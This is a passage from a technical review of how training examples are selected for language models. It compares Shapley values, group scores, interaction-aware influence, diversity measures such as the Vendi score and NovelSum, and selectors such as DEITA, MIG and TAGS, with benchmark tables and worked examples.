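But adding one more example to the pool can undo this repair. B′ is a near-copy of B, also worth 3, with an interaction of −2.7 with B and +1 with each of A and A′. Adding it changes the Shapley values to 3.75 for A and A′ and 2.65 for B and B′. Top-2 selection then picks A and A′ again, which are worth 5.5 together, although A and B are still worth 9. Each score includes a discount for the example's near-copy, but that discount is an average over the pool and does not change once the near-copy has been selected.

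Wang and colleagues show that the problem is general. In their example, three people hold data for a test that covers three topics equally. If each person's data covers a different topic, any two datasets together give an accuracy of 2/3. If instead the first two people's datasets cover the same two topics and the third person's covers the remaining one, the first two together still give 2/3, but the first and third give 1. Each person's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the choice of pair matters.

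A theorem shows that for any list of Shapley values and any two sets of examples, some utility function consistent with those values favours the first set and another favours the second. Comparing sets by their Shapley values can therefore be no better than guessing, unless we make further assumptions about the utility function u(S). Real utility functions are not arbitrary, so the comparison may still work in practice, but it is not guaranteed to.

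Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain why top-k selection can fail in practice. Accuracy on a validation set averages over many kinds of question, so a single score per example doesn't show which kinds the example helps with. The k highest-scoring examples can then include many duplicates or come from a single class. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate score for each validation item. It combines these scores with a function that flattens out, so further help on an item counts for less when the chosen examples already cover it.

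### Groups that look equal one example at a time

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested directly whether individual scores miss something that affects training. They scored an example by taking one training step on it and measuring how the model's loss changed on 128 reference examples. For a group, they compared the average of its members' individual scores with a group score, the change in loss after one step on the whole group at once.

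They then built groups with nearly equal average scores but very different contents. They sorted a corpus into 20 clusters by embedding and drew each group from one to 20 of them. Within each cluster, they mixed examples from above and below a target score so that the average matched the target. The group scores ranged much more widely than the groups' average individual scores.

In the experiment's first setting, a 400-million-parameter model continued pretraining on rephrased web text, in groups of 5,120 or 10,240 passages. In the second, which is closer to alignment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with checkable answers, in groups of 128 or 512. Jiao and Xiong compared three ways of selecting groups: at random, by average individual score, and by group score. The two score-based methods made higher-scoring groups more likely to be chosen,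 but not certain to be.

| Setting and group size | Random groups | Chosen by average individual score | Chosen by group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 5,120 | 30.86 | 31.20 | 31.99 |
| Pretraining, 10,240 | 30.82 | 30.54 | 31.00 |
| Reasoning, 128 | 34.21 | 33.53 | 35.22 |
| Reasoning, 512 | 33.96 | 34.16 | 35.15 |

The numbers are average accuracies, in per cent, over eight tests for pretraining and six for reasoning. Selecting by group scores gave the highest accuracy in every row. Selecting by individual scores did about as well as random choice, as expected when all the groups have almost the same individual scores. The design therefore shows that group scores carry extra information, but not how far ordinary top-k selection falls short on a natural pool, where individual scores vary.

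The pretraining advantage is also narrower than it looks from the averages. Jiao and Xiong emphasise three tests on which the model has to write out an answer. With groups of 5,120, the model trained on the groups with the best group scores gained a total of 12.2 points over the starting model on those tests, about 8.7 of which came from the reading test SQuAD. The average over the other seven tests is 34.24 for group scores and 34.19 for individual scores. With groups of 10,240, there is no such gain on SQuAD. The model trained on data chosen by group score got 9.65, the same as with individual scores and less than the 10.47 with random groups.

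The reasoning results were steadier, with a lead of about one point over random choice at both group sizes. At the smaller size, most of the lead came from two closely related coding tests. At the larger size, it was spread more evenly across the tests.

### Why the average hides the difference

A model with a single parameter x shows how two groups of examples can have equal individual scores but different effects. Let x start at 0 and let the reference loss be (x − 1)²/2, which is 0.5 at the start and zero at x = 1. Suppose one example would move x by 2 and another would move it by 0. Alone, the first overshoots to x = 2, where the loss is again 0.5, and the second changes nothing, so both score zero. One step on the two together averages their moves, which takes x to 1 and cuts the loss from 0.5 to zero.

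Now take two examples that each move x by 0. They also score zero each, and together they do nothing.

The same calculation works for any loss with a constant curvature. If an example moves x by s, the loss changes by as + bs²/2, where a is the slope at the starting point and b is the curvature. Averaging the examples' separate effects gives

a × mean(s) + (b/2) × mean(s²)

and taking the averaged step gives

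a × mean(s) + (b/2) × mean(s)²

The slope terms are identical, so the two lines differ by b/2 times the variance of the steps, mean(s²) − mean(s)². In the example, b is 1 and the steps 2 and 0 have a variance of 1, so the gap is 0.5, as found above.

Real models have many parameters and a curvature that changes from place to place, so the equality becomes a bound. Jiao and Xiong prove that

|average individual score − group score| ≤ (βη²/2) σ²

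where β is an upper limit on the curvature of the reference loss and η is the step size. The quantity σ², which they call gradient diversity, is the average squared distance between each example's gradient and the mean gradient of the group. If all the gradients are identical, the gap is zero. If they point in many directions, individual scores can mislead.

The proof covers plain gradient steps, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step. The proof also gives only an upper bound on the gap. Gradient diversity still predicted the gap fairly well in the experiments, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.63 across both corpora and all group sizes. Two measures of textual variety, the Vendi score and the compression ratio, had rank correlations of at most 0.48 and 0.57.

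A developer can therefore compute gradient diversity for every group, take the more resource-intensive group step only where diversity is highest, and rely on individual scores for the rest. When Jiao and Xiong used this method to check 20% of the groups, they recovered 75% of those in the top tenth, compared with 20% when they picked groups at random. When they computed gradients for only a tenth of the examples in each group, they still recovered 69% and used about a quarter of the memory needed to score every group in full. They ran this test on the groups with matched scores, where individual scores are least informative, so the results on an ordinary pool could differ.

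### Selectors that discount overlap

Scoring ready-made groups is still not the same as building a set from millions of candidates. Jiao and Xiong also tested two selectors that build sets one example at a time and adjust each candidate's score for the examples already chosen. The first, GREATS, starts from how well a candidate's gradient agrees with the gradient of the reference examples. It then subtracts a penalty for agreement with the chosen set:

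score(z) = ⟨g_z, g_ref⟩ − η ⟨g_z, Σ g_chosen⟩

Once an example is chosen, the scores of its near-copies fall because their gradients are nearly identical to its gradient. The other method, GMRel, trains a small model to predict each example's influence, then lowers the prediction more for examples that are more similar, on average, to those already chosen.

Jiao and Xiong compared them with random choice and with three per-sample methods, including GradSim, which ranks examples by gradient agreement alone. The pools held 716,800 rephrased web passages, with 1, 10 or 50 paraphrases of each source document.

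| Average accuracy on eight tests | 1 paraphrase | 10 paraphrases | 50 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.38 | 29.58 | 28.10 |
| GradSim | 28.92 | 28.04 | 26.99 |
| GMRel | 31.36 | 30.40 | 27.67 |
| GREATS | 31.87 | 30.27 | 27.90 |

All three per-sample methods did worse than random choice on every pool. GREATS and GMRel beat random choice on the pools with 1 and 10 paraphrases, but again because of SQuAD. On the first pool, GMRel scored 25.2 on SQuAD against 9.8 for random choice. Without SQuAD, random choice had a higher average than either method on both pools. With 50 paraphrases, where discounting overlap should help most, both methods trailed random choice even with SQuAD. Jiao and Xiong report that GMRel overtook random choice on that pool once they roughly tripled the weight on similarity. These runs used a single training seed, so small differences mean little.

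The groups that GradSim chose from the first pool had high group scores as well as high individual scores, but they were the least varied and led to the worst model. A group score based on a single training step is also a stand-in for u(S), and it can differ from the effect of training for hundreds of steps.

### Adding an interaction term to influence

In the averaging example, the two steps correct each other. Redundancy appears when steps accumulate, as they do over a training run. Suppose the loss is again (x − 1)²/2, x starts at 0, and two examples each move x by 0.5. Either example alone cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a gain of 0.375. The two gains add up to 0.75, which is more than the entire loss. Together, the examples move x to 1 and gain only 0.5, so their interaction is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

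Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, build this effect into a selection rule. Ordinary influence uses only the slope of the target, such as the loss on a validation set, so a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. Heo and colleagues add the curvature. When S is the set chosen so far, the estimated change in the target from adding a candidate z is

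m(z | S) = −(1/N) ∇f · u_z + (1/N²) u_S · H u_z + (1/2N²) u_z · H u_z

Here f is the target, H is its curvature, N is the size of the original training set, u_z is the shift z would cause in the model's parameters, and u_S is the sum of those shifts over the chosen set. Lower values are better. The first term is ordinary influence. The second term rises when z would change the target in the same way as the examples already chosen, which makes z a worse choice. The last term depends only on z and penalises very large shifts.

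For simple classifiers, the formula implies that two similar examples with the same label are redundant, while two with different labels help more together than separately because they mark the boundary between the classes.

Heo and colleagues used the rule to choose training images for small networks. When the budget was small, ordinary influence chose mostly images from a few classes, and the resulting networks did worse than those trained on randomly chosen images. The new rule chose about as even a mix of classes as random selection did, and gave a lower test loss at every budget.

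For each of seven tasks, they then selected 5% of the 270,000 instruction-tuning examples that Xia and colleagues had used for LESS, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B five times on each selection. Random choice averaged 63.0 over the seven tasks, compared with 57.3 for ordinary influence and 66.9 for the new rule. Ordinary influence scored below random choice on six of the seven. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where ordinary influence scored 19.4, random choice 46.8 and the new rule 52.7.

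This is strong evidence that the ordinary sum can mislead a selector, but it doesn't isolate redundancy as the cause. The new rule adds both a discount for overlap and a penalty on large individual shifts, and the comparison doesn't test them separately. Gradient size alone can hurt selection, which is why LESS compares only the directions of gradients. In Heo and colleagues' test, LESS averaged 61.2, still below random choice, because it scored 8.8% on AQuA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. On the other six tasks, LESS averaged 69.9 and random choice 69.4. Heo and colleagues' rule averaged 72.8 on those six, an advantage that neither a correction for size nor LESS's low AQuA score explains.

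### Sums that predict very well

The strongest objection to this argument is that adding up per-example terms often works. *Datamodels* (2022) reports experiments on image classifiers trained on random subsets of a dataset, in some cases half of it. Each test image had its own linear function, with one fixed weight for each training example and no interactions between examples. Given the list of examples in a subset, this function accurately predicted how confidently a network newly trained on that subset would classify the image, even though training took hundreds of steps on a loss with no simple shape.

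Later work extended the result to language models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate exactly how a model's final loss would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example, following the effect through the entire training run. They then add up these responses to predict the loss if a group of examples were removed. To test the predictions, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction data, then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) also predicts the effect of removals by adding per-example terms.

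Sums probably do this well because random removals are the most favourable case for them. Interactions could therefore still be as important as the critics say.

Part of the explanation is that a 1% change is small. Any smooth curve looks straight close up, and the gap in the one-parameter example shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving both steps cuts it from 0.5 to 0.125. Ilyas and Engstrom found that their predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, with a visible decline by 20%, which they attribute to curvature. Selecting 5% of a pool is a much larger change, since it removes 95% of the data. Their method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard procedures don't always do so.

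Size can't be the whole explanation, since linear datamodels also worked when half the data was missing. There, randomness matters more. Let x_i be 1 if example i is in the training set and 0 if not, and suppose each example enters independently with probability p. A pairwise interaction contributes φ_ij only when both examples are present, that is, when x_i x_j = 1. This product can be rewritten as

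x_i x_j = p x_i + p x_j − p² + (x_i − p)(x_j − p)

Every term on the right except the last is additive. A linear datamodel can therefore account for most of the interactions by giving each example the coefficient v_i + p Σ φ_ij, which is its value alone plus its average interaction with a random set. For A, A′ and B, with p = 1/2, this gives A a coefficient of 3.25, the same as its Shapley value. The last term averages zero over random sets, and if there are many weak interactions, the parts of that term also tend to cancel within any one set. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) studies this setting, with each example included independently at random, and gives theoretical reasons why linear functions fit well.

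Top-k selection doesn't produce random sets. If a pool contains 100 near-copies of one example, a random half will contain between 40 and 60 of them more than 95% of the time. Within that range, one copy more or less hardly matters, so a straight line fits and gives each copy a value close to zero. A rule that ranks by this value would probably drop all 100 and lose what they teach. A rule that scores each copy as if it were the only one would rate them all highly and might keep all 100. Both rules produce sets that never appeared among the random halves, and the errors in the straight-line fit, which used to cancel, now all go in the same direction.

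*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) makes the same distinction in reviewing this work. There are theoretical reasons to expect that adding up the effects of individual examples gives a limited error when the changes are random, but random changes may not represent important cases such as removing many closely related examples. High-scoring examples are often closely related, and Heo and colleagues found near-zero correlations for summed influence in some tests that removed groups of similar examples.

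How much a sum misses also depends on the task. Heidari and colleagues compared linear datamodels with models that allow interactions among any number of training groups. On a reasoning task they built so that some groups were interchangeable and others had to appear together, the linear model's prediction error was 66.9% of the variation in outcomes, and the best interaction model's was 7.1%. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the linear model explained 58% of the variation, a model limited to interactions between pairs explained 57%, and a single interaction model without that limit explained 67%. On ordinary news classification, the gains from modeling interactions were small and depended on how many subsets they had observed.

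Even a clear gain in prediction doesn't always lead to a better choice of data. In another version of the reasoning task, one method was much better than the others at identifying which groups belonged together. But when Heidari and colleagues used the methods to rank candidate training sets, several methods put equally good sets at the top. A selector has to put a good set first, and it can do that even if its estimates of the other sets are rather inaccurate.

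## Diversity and how it is measured

Comparing gradients, or training on examples together, can show how much the examples overlap, but both take a lot of compute on a large pool. Most selection methods instead use the diversity of the set as a proxy for overlap. They usually measure it by comparing embeddings, which takes less compute. Unlike coverage, diversity depends only on the chosen examples, not on the pool or the tasks.

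A set can be very diverse and still represent the pool badly, because the examples that differ most from the rest are often outliers. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, ranked a pool of 396,000 examples by each example's total distance from the others and selected the 10,000 most distant. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) was 0.79 within this set and 0.63 within random sets. But when they divided the pool into 1,000 clusters, the selected set covered the equivalent of only about 90 evenly filled clusters, compared with about 890 for random sets.

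Models trained on the outliers did about as well as models trained on random sets, scoring 6.30 against 6.18 on MT-Bench and 74.0% against 75.5% on AlpacaEval. Yang and colleagues had already removed every example shorter than 256 tokens, because short examples were often both poor and far from the other examples, and the result depended on this cleaning. On an uncleaned pool, a rule that selects unusual examples will pick many broken ones.

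### Diverse in what?

A set of questions asking for the capital of every country is diverse in topic but contains only one task. The two questions about converting 20 miles to kilometres differ only in wording. A set can also cover hundreds of topics in the same tone, so topic diversity doesn't stop a model from picking up a trait that all the examples share. Jiao and Xiong's gradient diversity instead measures whether the examples would push the model in different directions.

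When diversity is measured with embeddings, the choice of embedding determines which texts count as similar. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found that diversity measures could not track differences in subject matter when they used an embedding trained to capture writing style. In *From Tags to Trees*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a cluster of embeddings may reflect a shared style or shared knowledge, and that it is hard to tell which. They prefer to have a language model label each example with tags such as "prime factorization", which a person can read and check.

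Even once the dimension is chosen, diversity has several parts. Su and colleagues separate variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the examples fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). A customer-service dataset might contain requests about billing, refunds and delivery. Adding requests about lost passwords increases its variety. If 95% of the requests concern billing, its balance is poor. Its disparity is low however many categories it has, because all the requests are about shopping.

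### The measures and some small tests

In the formulas below, s_ij is the similarity of examples i and j, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and d_ij = 1 − s_ij is their distance. The simplest measure is the mean pairwise distance, the average of d_ij over all pairs in the set.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology. They put the similarities in an n × n matrix K, divide it by n, and take the eigenvalues λ_i of the result, which add up to 1:

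Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i )

If all n examples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the Vendi score is 1. If all are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. The score is therefore an effective number of distinct examples. For two identical examples and one unrelated to them, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is about 1.89. It is below 2 because the two kinds are unevenly represented.

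*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) generalised this to a family of scores, (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which a lower order q gives more weight to rare kinds of example. The same three examples score 1.94 at order 0.5 and 1.5 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue counts.

The log-determinant, log det K, measures the volume spanned by the examples' embedding vectors. For two examples with similarity s, it equals log(1 − s²), which is 0 if they are unrelated, −1.66 at a similarity of 0.9, and minus infinity if they are identical. A single exact duplicate therefore makes the whole set's score minus infinity. With plain cosine similarity, the same happens when the set has more examples than the embedding has dimensions, because the vectors can't all point in independent directions. Developers avoid this by using a different similarity function or adding a small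 constant to the matrix.

Some measures need no embeddings. The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, so repetitive text has a high ratio. Compression detects repeated strings but not repeated meanings, so the two questions about miles would still count as somewhat varied. Tag coverage is the number of different tags in the set. It does not measure how evenly examples are spread across tags, because one example is enough to cover a tag.

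Yang and colleagues proposed a measure called NovelSum, which adds up how novel each example is relative to the others:

NovelSum = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (1 / rank_i(j))^α × σ(j)^β × d_ij

The rank is 1 for the nearest neighbour of example i in the set, 2 for the next nearest and so on, so differences from close neighbours count most. The factor σ(j) is larger where the pool is dense around example j. Yang and colleagues included it because examples about mathematics or code often lie close together even though a model can learn different things from them. They set α to 1 and β to 0.5.

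Two sets of four examples on a line are enough to show how these measures disagree. One set has two examples at 0 and two at 1, and the other has four evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The distance between examples is their distance on the line.

| Measure | Two at 0, two at 1 | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Log-determinant | −∞ | −1.9 |
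| NovelSum per example, without the density factor | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Mean pairwise distance gives the set of duplicates the higher diversity score, and this error grows as the sets get larger. With many examples, two tight clusters at 0 and 1 have a mean distance of about 1/2, because half of all pairs lie at opposite ends, while points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean distance of about 1/3.

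NovelSum only partly fixes this problem. If the pool is equally dense everywhere, it also ranks the two clusters higher in large sets, at about 0.69 per example against 0.63. Raising α to 2 would restore the right order. However, real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments an α of 2 made NovelSum a worse predictor of model performance.

### Testing measures against known differences

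Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in October 2026. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one of variety, balance or disparity increased from one dataset to the next, and checked whether each measure ranked the five in the right order. One version of the test used artificial points, and the other used sentences from Wikipedia, with article topics as categories.

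Six measures, including the Vendi score, did well on all three components with artificial points, but none did as well with real sentences. The log-determinant's correlation with the true order of disparity fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, lost about half of its average correlation, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph and measures the entropy of its structure, did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88 on the Wikipedia sentences. The Vendi score averaged 0.77.

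No measure responded to one component alone, so a developer can't tell from a higher score whether a set has gained new categories or spread its examples more evenly over the old ones. The ranking of measures also depended on the embedding. Mean pairwise distance responded weakly to balance with one embedding and strongly with another. NovelSum was not among the 21 measures.

### What lies behind the 0.97 correlation

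Yang and colleagues asked a more practical question, which is whether a measure predicts how well a model performs after training on the set. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, by several selection methods, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on every one. They repeated the exercise with 25 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B. Performance was the sum of standardised scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They compared NovelSum with eleven earlier measures, some of which appear here:

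| Measure | Correlation, LLaMA-3-8B | Correlation, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (share of distinct words) | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Total cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia (spread around cluster centres) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Cluster entropy (evenness across clusters) | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

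Each figure is the average of an ordinary correlation and a rank correlation. NovelSum does best on both models by a clear margin, but its 0.97 overstates what a developer can expect from it.

In 24 of the LLaMA runs, Yang and colleagues built the dataset by repeating between 1 and 5,000 different examples until they had 10,000. Training on one example 10,000 times produces a very poor model, so any measure that detects repetition will appear to predict that result. Mean distance doesn't detect it. It was 0.634 both for 100 examples repeated 100 times each and for 10,000 examples drawn at random.

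Quality was not strictly fixed either. Yang and colleagues removed anomalous examples but used no quality filters, and they assumed without measuring that the sets had similar average quality. Some of the sets came from Alpaca and Dolly, two older datasets that Liu and colleagues put in their noisy pool for DEITA. These sets had low NovelSum scores and produced poor models, but poor responses could explain the models' performance as well as low diversity does.

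The most controlled comparison is among the five methods that chose from the same pool for both models. Ranking them by NovelSum gives nearly the same order as ranking them by performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 for LLaMA and 0.7 for Qwen. This is encouraging, but it rests on five data points. The published settings of α and β were also the best of those tried on the LLaMA runs, so the 0.90 on Qwen is the fairer figure.

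Su and colleagues object to this kind of test in principle, because a measure may predict performance by picking up something other than diversity. Yang and colleagues would probably accept that, since they define their target as the kind of diversity that benefits instruction tuning. A developer choosing data may not care about the distinction, but it matters more for the critics' argument, because a measure validated by performance can't also provide independent evidence that diversity improves performance.

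### Filtering out near-duplicates

The simplest way to select for diversity is to go on choosing by score but skip anything too close to an example already chosen. Liu and colleagues do this in DEITA:

1. Multiply each example's complexity score by its quality score.
2. Sort the pool by the product, highest first.
3. Go down the list and keep an example only if its cosine similarity to the nearest one already kept is below 0.9.
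4. Stop when the budget is full.

The paper gives the third condition as a distance below 0.9, which would let in near-duplicates, but later implementations use similarity instead. The filter keeps only whichever of the two questions about miles comes first.

In Liu and colleagues' tests of diversity rules with the clean pool, the filter scored 6.17 on MT-Bench, a rule that admitted an example only if it brought a new tag scored 6.10, and random choice scored 5.82. With the noisy pool, the filter scored 4.68, the new-tag rule 4.46, and random choice 4.34. The gains on the noisy pool are hard to trust, because random choice from that pool scored 4.93 in the same paper's tests of per-sample scores. The two random baselines differ by 0.59, which is more than the filter's gain of 0.34.

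The threshold is also hard to set. Yang and colleagues needed different values for LLaMA and Qwen embeddings. When they applied the filter without quality scores, it did worse than random selection on LLaMA but better on Qwen. A fixed threshold treats all permitted examples alike, even those just inside it, and excludes any example just outside it, however good that example is.

### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

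A smoother approach is to define a measure f(S) of the whole set and add whichever example raises it most, one at a time. This is called greedy selection. It works provably well when f is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns: an example adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, whenever S is a subset of T and x is in neither,

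f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

Tag coverage has this property because any tag that is new to the larger set is also new to the smaller one. Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose one example covers tags a, b and c, another covers d, e and f, and a third covers b, c, d and e. If only two can be chosen, greedy selection takes the third first and can then add only one more tag, for a total of five. Choosing the first two would cover all six.

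In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that the greedy set always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Suppose the budget is k examples. Adding all k examples of the best set to the current set would at least close the gap to the best value. Because returns diminish, at least one of those examples must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy method picks an example at least that good. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, so k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap, which never exceeds 1/e.

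The guarantee requires a measure that is submodular, is zero for an empty set and never falls as the set grows. It also requires that the budget count examples rather than tokens and that each step find the best addition. Several diversity measures fail at least one of these conditions. Two unrelated examples have a Vendi score of 2, and adding a copy of one lowers it to 1.89. The log-determinant is submodular, but when every example has a similarity of 1 to itself, no addition can raise it. NovelSum is 0 for a single example and rises with the second, so it is not submodular.

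Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to f and not u(S), so a set with at least 63% of the best possible tag coverage may still produce a bad model.

Yang and colleagues use the greedy method on NovelSum anyway and call the result NovelSelect. At each step, it computes how novel each candidate is relative to the examples already chosen and adds the most novel one. Choosing 10,000 examples from their pool took less than an hour on one processor. LLaMA models trained on these examples scored 6.47 on MT-Bench and 78.1% on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs. Random choice gave 6.18 and 75.5%, and the best earlier diversity method, which draws equally from clusters, gave 6.33 and 75.5%. NovelSelect therefore has some practical value even without a guarantee, although the comparison covers only one model and two chat tests.

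### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) builds quality and diversity into a single formula. It is a probability distribution over sets, in which the probability of S is proportional to the determinant of a matrix with entries q_i s_ij q_j, where q_i is the quality of example i. Taking logarithms separates the two aims:

log P(S) = 2 Σ log q_i + log det K_S + constant

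The first term increases with the quality of the examples, and the second is the log-determinant from above. Suppose three examples have qualities of 5, 5 and 3, where the first two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 and the third is unrelated to both. The pair of near-copies has a weight of 25 × 25 × (1 − 0.81) ≈ 119. Pairing one of them with the third example gives 25 × 9 = 225, so the DPP is more likely to select the mixed pair. If the similarity of the first two were below 0.8, it would be more likely to select them instead. A DPP therefore has no fixed similarity threshold, and higher-quality examples can be more alike and still be likely to be selected together.

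Methods of this type are hard to apply to large datasets. *MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that they need the similarities between high-dimensional embeddings, which take a lot of storage and computation. For Tulu 3, an open collection of about 939,000 instruction examples, the full similarity matrix would have nearly 900 billion entries.

### Information gain over a graph of labels

MIG, short for maximising information gain, avoids comparing pairs of examples by comparing labels. A tagging model first labels every example in the pool and DEITA's scorers rate it. For Tulu 3 this produced 4,531 labels. The method links labels with very similar meanings, such as "story write" and "fiction write". A chosen example adds its score to each of its labels, and part of that amount spreads to linked labels. The value of a set is

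E(S) = Σ_labels (amount on the label)^0.8

The exponent creates the diminishing returns. An example with a score of 1 adds 1 to the value if its label is empty, but only about 0.32 if the label already holds 100. An example on the crowded label can still be chosen, but it would need a score of about 3 to add as much as the first example with a score of 1 on the empty label.

This measure is submodular and never falls as samples are added, so exact greedy selection would have the 63% guarantee. To save time, Chen and colleagues estimate each gain from the slope of the function instead of calculating it exactly, which makes the guarantee only approximate. They report that selection from Tulu 3 ran more than 100 times faster than with embedding-based methods.

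They chose 50,000 examples and fine-tuned three models on them. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55.3 over a mix of knowledge and chat tests, compared with 51.8 for random selection and 53.6 for the full Tulu 3 pool. The gain over the full pool came from the chat tests. On the six knowledge tests, training on the full pool was better, at 68.8 against 67.6, mostly because of school mathematics. ZIP, which selects sets with a low compression ratio, did worse than random selection on all three models. With Llama, it scored 18 points lower on school mathematics and 15 points lower on coding. One likely reason is that mathematics and code reuse the same symbols and phrases, which raises the compression ratio.

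### How much weight quality gets

DEITA ranks examples by quality and complexity, and uses diversity only to reject examples. MIG multiplies each label by the example's quality score. *D3* (2025) multiplies diversity, difficulty and dependability, and repeatedly adds the example with the largest product. Diversity is the distance to the nearest example already chosen. Difficulty is high when the model's prediction of the response is confident but wrong, and low when many continuations are reasonable. Dependability is the probability that a stronger model would rate the example as good.

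The product has no explicit weights, but a factor influences the choice only to the extent that it varies between examples. In the two better datasets the paper used, nearly every example had a dependability close to 1, so dependability had little influence there. The experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5% of each dataset and had a judge compare the result with a model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the two models were equally good.

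| Rule for choosing 5% | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| D3 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| D3 without diversity | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| D3 without difficulty | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| D3 without dependability | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Removing diversity hurt performance more than removing either of the other factors, and made the method worse than random choice on all three datasets. This directly supports the critics of top-k selection, because without diversity the method selects examples by a per-sample score alone. But instruction-following difficulty is also a per-sample score, and it did better than random choice on all three. How much ignoring diversity hurts appears to depend on how narrow a group of examples the score favors. On a fourth dataset, of sales scripts from the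 shopping service Taobao Live, instruction-following difficulty scored 0.71, random choice 0.93 and D3 1.11.

TAGS extends MIG with finer tags, which a language model groups into a ten-level tree. An example about matrix decomposition therefore also counts towards linear algebra and the broader subjects above it. Niu and colleagues, who developed TAGS, report that each example's weight is 0.8 times DEITA's quality score plus 0.2 times its complexity score, and that the exponent for diminishing returns is 0.85.

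The results below come from both papers. They are averages over the same mix of tests for models trained on 50,000 Tulu 3 examples.

| Model | Random choice | Instruction-following difficulty | DEITA | MIG | TAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 55.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | – | 47.7 | 51.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | – | 58.1 | 59.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 62.1 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
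| Qwen3-4B | 58.0 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 51.1 |

MIG beat random choice on all six models, and TAGS did so on all three where Niu and colleagues tried it. DEITA, with its all-or-nothing filter, beat random choice on only two of six. Instruction-following difficulty was the best of the older methods on Qwen3-8B, ahead of MIG, but fell below random choice on the smallest model. The methods that discount repetition gradually are at least more consistent. On Qwen3-8B, TAGS also scored 3.5 points higher than training on the whole pool, which averaged 60.4. Niu and colleagues report this as a gain of 5.84%, which is a relative figure.

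Much of TAGS's performance comes from its quality scores. Putting all the weight on quality raised the Qwen3-8B average to 64.4, higher than with the published weight of 0.8. The average fell to 58.9, below random selection, when all the weight was on complexity. Niu and colleagues kept the mixture because it did slightly better on some reasoning and chat tests. Finer tags raised the average from MIG's 61.5 to 63.5, and arranging them in a tree added only another 0.4.

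Neither paper isolates the benefit of diminishing returns. With an exponent of 1, a set's value would be the sum of its examples' scores, which depend on their ratings and tags, and both methods would reduce to top-k selection. Niu and colleagues tried exponents of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and Chen and colleagues considered only exponents below 1. The gains over DEITA could therefore come partly from scoring examples by their tags. Chen and colleagues also tuned the number of labels and the strength of the links on the tests they report, an advantage the competing methods mostly didn't have.

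TAGS can also select examples for a particular task. The developer maps a benchmark's questions onto the tree, and the method penalises sets whose mix of tags differs from the benchmark's. With 10,000 examples, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 85.7% to 89.7%, and on a set of graduate-level science questions from 30.3% to 31.8%. Because the penalty favours sets that resemble the benchmark, it can lead to choosing examples that are more alike.

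## Coverage and the strength of random selection

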